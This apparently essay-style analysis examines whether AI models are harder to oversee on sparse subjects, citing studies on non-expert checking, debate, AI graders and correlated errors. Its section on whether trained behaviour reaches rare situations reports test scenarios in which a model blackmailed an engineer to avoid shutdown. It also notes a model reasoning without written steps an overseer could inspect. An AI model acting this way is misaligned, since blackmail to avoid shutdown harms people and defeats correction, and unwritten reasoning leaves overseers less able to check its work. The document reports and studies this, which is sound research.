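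Evidence about private or specialist work is thinner still. Zhu tested whether scores on other benchmarks could predict scores on four "economic" benchmarks, such as GDPval, which imitate paid professional tasks. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on the economic benchmark left out. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with some statistical methods. The other scores included the remaining economic benchmarks, which probably made prediction easier. GDPval is also a benchmark, so Zhu leaves open whether any of these scores predict performance in real jobs.

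Tests designed for a particular occupation may predict GDPval scores a little better than general tests do. Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues in which occupation-specific benchmarks did at least as well as general ones in most comparisons, but the study covered only ten models.

To find out whether rare-material tests are useful for private work, researchers would need scores for several dozen models on some company's internal tasks. They could then fit an equation such as

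private score = a + b × general index + c × rare-material score

If c were clearly above zero, the rare-material test would add information that ordinary benchmarks lack. The models should come from roughly the same period, or release date could produce a misleading correlation. For now, a company choosing a model for its own language would probably learn more from trying several models on a few dozen of its past tasks than from any public score.

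## Whether sparse subjects are harder to oversee

Overseeing a model means checking its work well enough to catch mistakes before anyone relies on it. The overseer may be a user reading an answer, a person whom a developer pays to rate answers, or a second AI model that grades the first. A simple argument suggests that all of them do worse on sparse subjects:

1. To check an answer, an overseer needs some grounds for judging it other than the model's own word.
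2. Sparse subjects offer fewer such grounds, because there are fewer experts, fewer reference works and less reliable AI graders.
3. Models make more mistakes on sparse subjects, but their answers don't sound any less certain.
4. More mistakes therefore go unnoticed.

How many go unnoticed depends on two quantities:

unnoticed errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time on a well-covered subject and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Unnoticed errors then make up 1% of its answers. If it is wrong 30% of the time on a sparse subject and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, the figure is 18%. Even if reviewers still caught 80%, it would be 6%, because there are more errors to miss. Sparse subjects can therefore be harder to oversee even if reviewers catch the same share of errors on every subject. It is harder to establish that they also catch a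 smaller share on sparse ones.

### People who know less than the model

GPQA, a set of science questions published in 2023, gives an early measure of how much expertise matters. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four options. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% if we discount clear errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average, got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

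Most of the non-experts in GPQA would have had little chance of noticing if a model had given them a wrong answer. GPQA shows what happens when the checker lacks training, but its subjects are hardly sparse, since university physics and chemistry fill thousands of textbooks. Its questions were chosen so that a web search wouldn't answer them.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well non-experts judge a model that is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. For each question, they gave an initial answer, chatted with a GPT-3.5 model, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's usual answer was right on three of the four.

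People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the chat. Always accepting the model's usual answer would have scored 75%.

The paper's counts show how people lost those four points. The model's usual answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people still answered correctly in 72 of them, or 37.5%. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. They gained about 9 percentage points by overruling the model when it was wrong, but lost about 13 by overruling it when it was right.

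In 20 of the 72, the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the chat, so these weren't successful checks. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by asking the question in several ways, or both. These 40 are a partial exception to the first premise, since a contradiction can expose a mistake to someone with no outside knowledge. But this kind of questioning won't expose a model that gives the same wrong answer consistently, as it might if its only source was wrong.

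The second study let people use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list GPT-4 had written of points to investigate. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it.

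After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the answer. If so, having references is not enough, because people may use them mainly to confirm what they have just read.

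Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and they averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing the model's answer may have moved both strong and weak researchers closer to the model's accuracy. The main results combine all four subjects, so they don't show whether people were worse at checking Lojban than contract law.

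#### Debate between models

One proposed aid for non-experts is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

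| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, assigned the true or the false side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but single judges still did poorly. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, their 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more reliable, with 75% correct, but they made up only 28% of the total.

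The study also used weaker AI models as judges. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the true statement about 85% of the time. The debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Some of the models evidently knew these topics well even though the public doesn't, so the experiment tests a gap in expertise more than sparsity in the training text.

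On a very sparse subject, the debaters may lack the relevant facts too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate between a model and a critic helps a weak AI judge only when the critic gives the judge a usable advantage. A critic that had never seen a village poet's name, for example, could do little to help the judge assess claims about that poet.

#### How people behave without expertise

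People who lack expertise also tend to check AI output less carefully. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals. The experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or only skimmed it.

Advice from a model can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 people. Access to AI advice almost eliminated the answer "I don't know", even though the researchers had designed the questions so that the advice was nearly always wrong. They did not test whether people react as strongly to advice that is usually right, which is more common.

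Expert overseers may be most useful on sparse subjects. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people and a model together beat either alone. They concluded that people probably contributed facts the model lacked and relied on it for the rest. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that human–AI teams did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A casual user asking about a region knows less than the AI. A local historian checking claims about her own region knows more, but there are few such historians.

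#### Combining partial knowledge

When nobody can answer a question alone, several specialists may still be able to rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist may not recognize a rare disease but can say that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgments of this kind. In the simplest case, each question has K options, and a specialist rules out one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of them. If the model chose the ruled-out option on a share q of the questions, then

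estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With four options and q = 10%, the estimate is 70%. The model is wrong on 30% of the questions, and the specialist happens to rule out its wrong answer on a third of those.

The method loses precision because any uncertainty in q is multiplied by K − 1. It also needs specialists who can rule something out, and neighboring fields may not have any for Lojban or a village's history.

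### Poor references and confident mistakes

Reference sources seem to be less reliable on more obscure subjects. While building Incompressible Knowledge Probes, Li checked candidate facts from Wikidata against other web sources. Among miscellaneous facts about the most obscure subjects, between 33% and 46% failed. A failed check doesn't prove that Wikidata was wrong, because there may have been no second source. But finding a single unsupported statement online doesn't help an overseer much more than finding none.

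Strong evidence supports the first half of the third premise, that models make more mistakes on rare facts. The second half, that their answers sound no less certain, depends more on the model and the type of question. In Li's tests, the share of wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on questions about founding years but was below 1% on questions about capitals. Capitals are better covered, but Li also points out that any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. A reader can't tell from an answer like "1874" whether the model recalled the year or made it up.

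Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that developers can reduce such guessing. A model that reliably abstained instead of guessing would make sparse subjects much easier to oversee, even if it answered no more questions about them correctly.

### AI graders in less-covered languages and fields

Developers and researchers increasingly have one model grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. An early study found that leading models agreed with human judgments over 80% of the time in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed how well AI grading carries over to other languages. Of 650 papers that mentioned AI graders, only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings.

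The survey reports that graders are least consistent in low-resource languages and often overestimate the quality of text in them. It also warns that AI graders are especially tempting where expert speakers are scarce, which is where researchers are least able to check the graders. Most of the 33 papers compared a grader with human or reference answers, but the survey counts a paper even if it made the comparison in only one language, and a grader that matches human judgments in Spanish may still be poor in Guarani.

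Results from specialist fields are mixed:

- *Polish public procurement law.* In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another model's grading of their answers diverged substantially from that of the human examiners.
- *European human rights cases.* *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models with one legal expert on 30 documents. Agreement was at best "fair" (0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the sample was too small to make even that reliable.
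- *Law exams.* In *LEXam* (2025), a panel of AI graders did better than three legal experts. Over 50 answers, the panel was closer than each expert to the average of the other two experts' scores in 34 to 37 cases.
- *Research ideas.* In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with those of human experts, who correlated at 0.57 with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that an AI grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when choosing between research reports, while pairs of experts agreed 58% of the time. That comparison used only ten pairs of reports.

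These studies differed in their graders as well as their subjects, so they don't establish that graders fail in obscure fields and succeed in familiar ones. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than the models in the Polish and human rights studies. *InsightPro* found that agreement with experts rose with the strength of the grader, starting from 0.43 for a model with 27 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers would need to use the same grader on comparable exams in, say, English and Polish law.

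The favorable results also depend on a fairly low standard. When experts' scores correlate at only 0.57, a grader can match that level of agreement and still often be wrong. *LEXam* also compares a panel with single experts, which favors the panel because averaging several scores removes some of the random variation in each.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how a grader can do well on average and still miss an interpretation that an examiner holds. Three trained examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Everyone agreed where the rules specified exactly how to award marks. But when graders had to judge the quality of the reasoning themselves, the examiners split two to one between two coherent interpretations. Most of the models followed the majority, and none reproduced the minority examiner's interpretation.

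Choosing the AI grader that agrees most with people on average would build the majority view into the grading. The examiner in the minority may have been wrong, but an overseer who relied on the models would never learn that the experts disagreed.

### When a second model repeats the error

Asking a second model is a cheap way to check an answer, but it works only if the two models make different mistakes. Li measured this for pairs of models on obscure questions that both got wrong, leaving out refusals. The measure is

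shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both got wrong

For closely related models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, the rate was usually between 30% and 55%. For models from different companies, the median was zero and the average was 2%.

Suppose two models each answer 40% of a set of obscure questions correctly, and an overseer trusts an answer only when both models give it.

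| | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 35% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 55% | 45% |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 50% | 2% |
| Both give the same answer | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Correct, when both give the same answer | 56% | 97% |

Agreement between the related models is barely better evidence of a correct answer than a coin toss, though it may seem reassuring because it occurs more than twice as often as agreement between the unrelated models. When those unrelated models do agree, it is very good evidence, but when they disagree, the overseer learns only that at least one of them is wrong.

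Models with similar names are not always closely related. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared fewer than 10% of their errors, which Li takes as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model substantially. But a few models from different companies shared many errors. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o and several other companies' models 36% to 50% of the time, perhaps because Baidu trained it on text written by other models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 shared 38% of their errors, but on only 21 questions. Since most developers don't disclose where their synthetic data comes from, an overseer can't assume that two companies' models are independent.

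The low rates between companies also come from questions with many possible wrong answers. Two models that invent a founding year will rarely invent the same one, but they will often make the same mistake when choosing between two options. In the Thai bar exam study, models of different sizes and from different companies converged on the same interpretation. A second company's model therefore seems useful for checking obscure dates, but much less so for checking obscure judgments.

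### Whether trained behavior reaches rare situations

Developers also train models to behave well, for example to be honest and to refuse to cause harm. This training can't cover every situation, so developers depend on the behavior carrying over to unfamiliar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

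Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, totaling 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

Training on just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of text worked equally well. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself faced no temptation. This training also improved behavior in a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test mostly improved the test score, so a developer who relied on that score would have overestimated how well the model would behave elsewhere.

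Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on habits from pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it didn't cover a model acting on its own in a company's email system. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats also helped, although the model never needed to use the tools.

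These situations were sparse in the safety training but not in the pretraining corpus, which presumably contains many stories about AI systems that turn on people. The experiments didn't vary how obscure the subject was, so it is unknown whether a model that behaves well when advising a hospital in English would behave equally well when handling records for an unusual trade. Models' safety behavior can also be weaker in some languages than in English, and a developer may have few speakers of those languages who could notice the problem.

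In later work at Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who can't judge an answer on an obscure subject might look for a mistake in the written reasoning instead, but there will be less of it to read.

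### Rare subjects that are easy to check

The main objection to the argument is that a subject's rarity is separate from how easy it is to check. Four examples show all the combinations of rare or common and easy or hard to check.

| Task | Coverage in training text | Is there an agreed way to check? | Who else could assess the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python program that adds two numbers | Very common | Yes, run it | Millions of programmers could read it |
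| Name the main cause of the French Revolution | Very common | No | Many historians could assess the argument |
| Write a Brainfuck program that adds two numbers | Rare | Yes, run it | Very few people could read it |
| Say what to choose in an unusual decision-theory problem | Rare | No | A small number of specialists could assess the argument |

The Brainfuck program is much easier to check than the claim about the French Revolution, even though models have seen far more text about the revolution. Tests showed that GPT-5.4 had solved nearly all of the esoteric-language problems, so nobody had to read its programs to check them.

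The same pattern appears in how models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that models rival the best humans in fields where a program can verify the answer, but lag behind in others, such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments. Fiction is one of the most common kinds of text, so lack of exposure is unlikely to explain the lag.

Still, when a language is rare, few people can check a program by reading it. Tests show only that the program works on the inputs someone thought to try, and a reviewer who can read the code may spot a mistake that the tests miss. Hardly anyone could do that with 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, though a reviewer could instead read the Python generator that produced them. Passing the tests would be less reassuring in a company's private language, where a program might also change customer records.

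How easily an answer can be checked also depends on who is checking. Someone without the regional encyclopaedia may find the minor poet's birthplace as hard to check as a question with no agreed answer. The second premise is therefore strongest when checking depends on experts, references or graders, and weakest when the overseer can run something and look at the result.

### Questions about Newcomb's problem

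Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, contains both kinds of question. In its best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and the predictor put $1,000,000 inside only if it predicted that you would take the closed box alone. You can take just the closed box or both.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the option that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected amounts are

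closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so it recommends taking only the closed box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the choice can bring about. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Philosophers have disagreed about the answer for decades.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about this and similar problems, including ones in which an agent deals with a copy of itself. Some of the questions, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, have answers that specialists agree on, and these are used to measure capability. The others ask what the agent should actually do. Specialists disagree about that, so these questions measure the model's attitude.

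The models' attitudes varied considerably, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across question types. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favor evidential decision theory.

The more capable models prefer evidential decision theory, but this doesn't establish that the theory is correct. The correlation could also come from the text those models trained on, or from later training that their developers have in common. In the Thai bar exam study, nearly all the models took the same side on a question that divided the experts, which is a reason for caution.

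An overseer can still check a good deal in decision theory. The capability questions show whether a model has misunderstood a theory, and a specialist can point out a calculation that doesn't support its conclusion. The disputed questions, however, have no answer key, and training on more text about the field would not by itself provide one.
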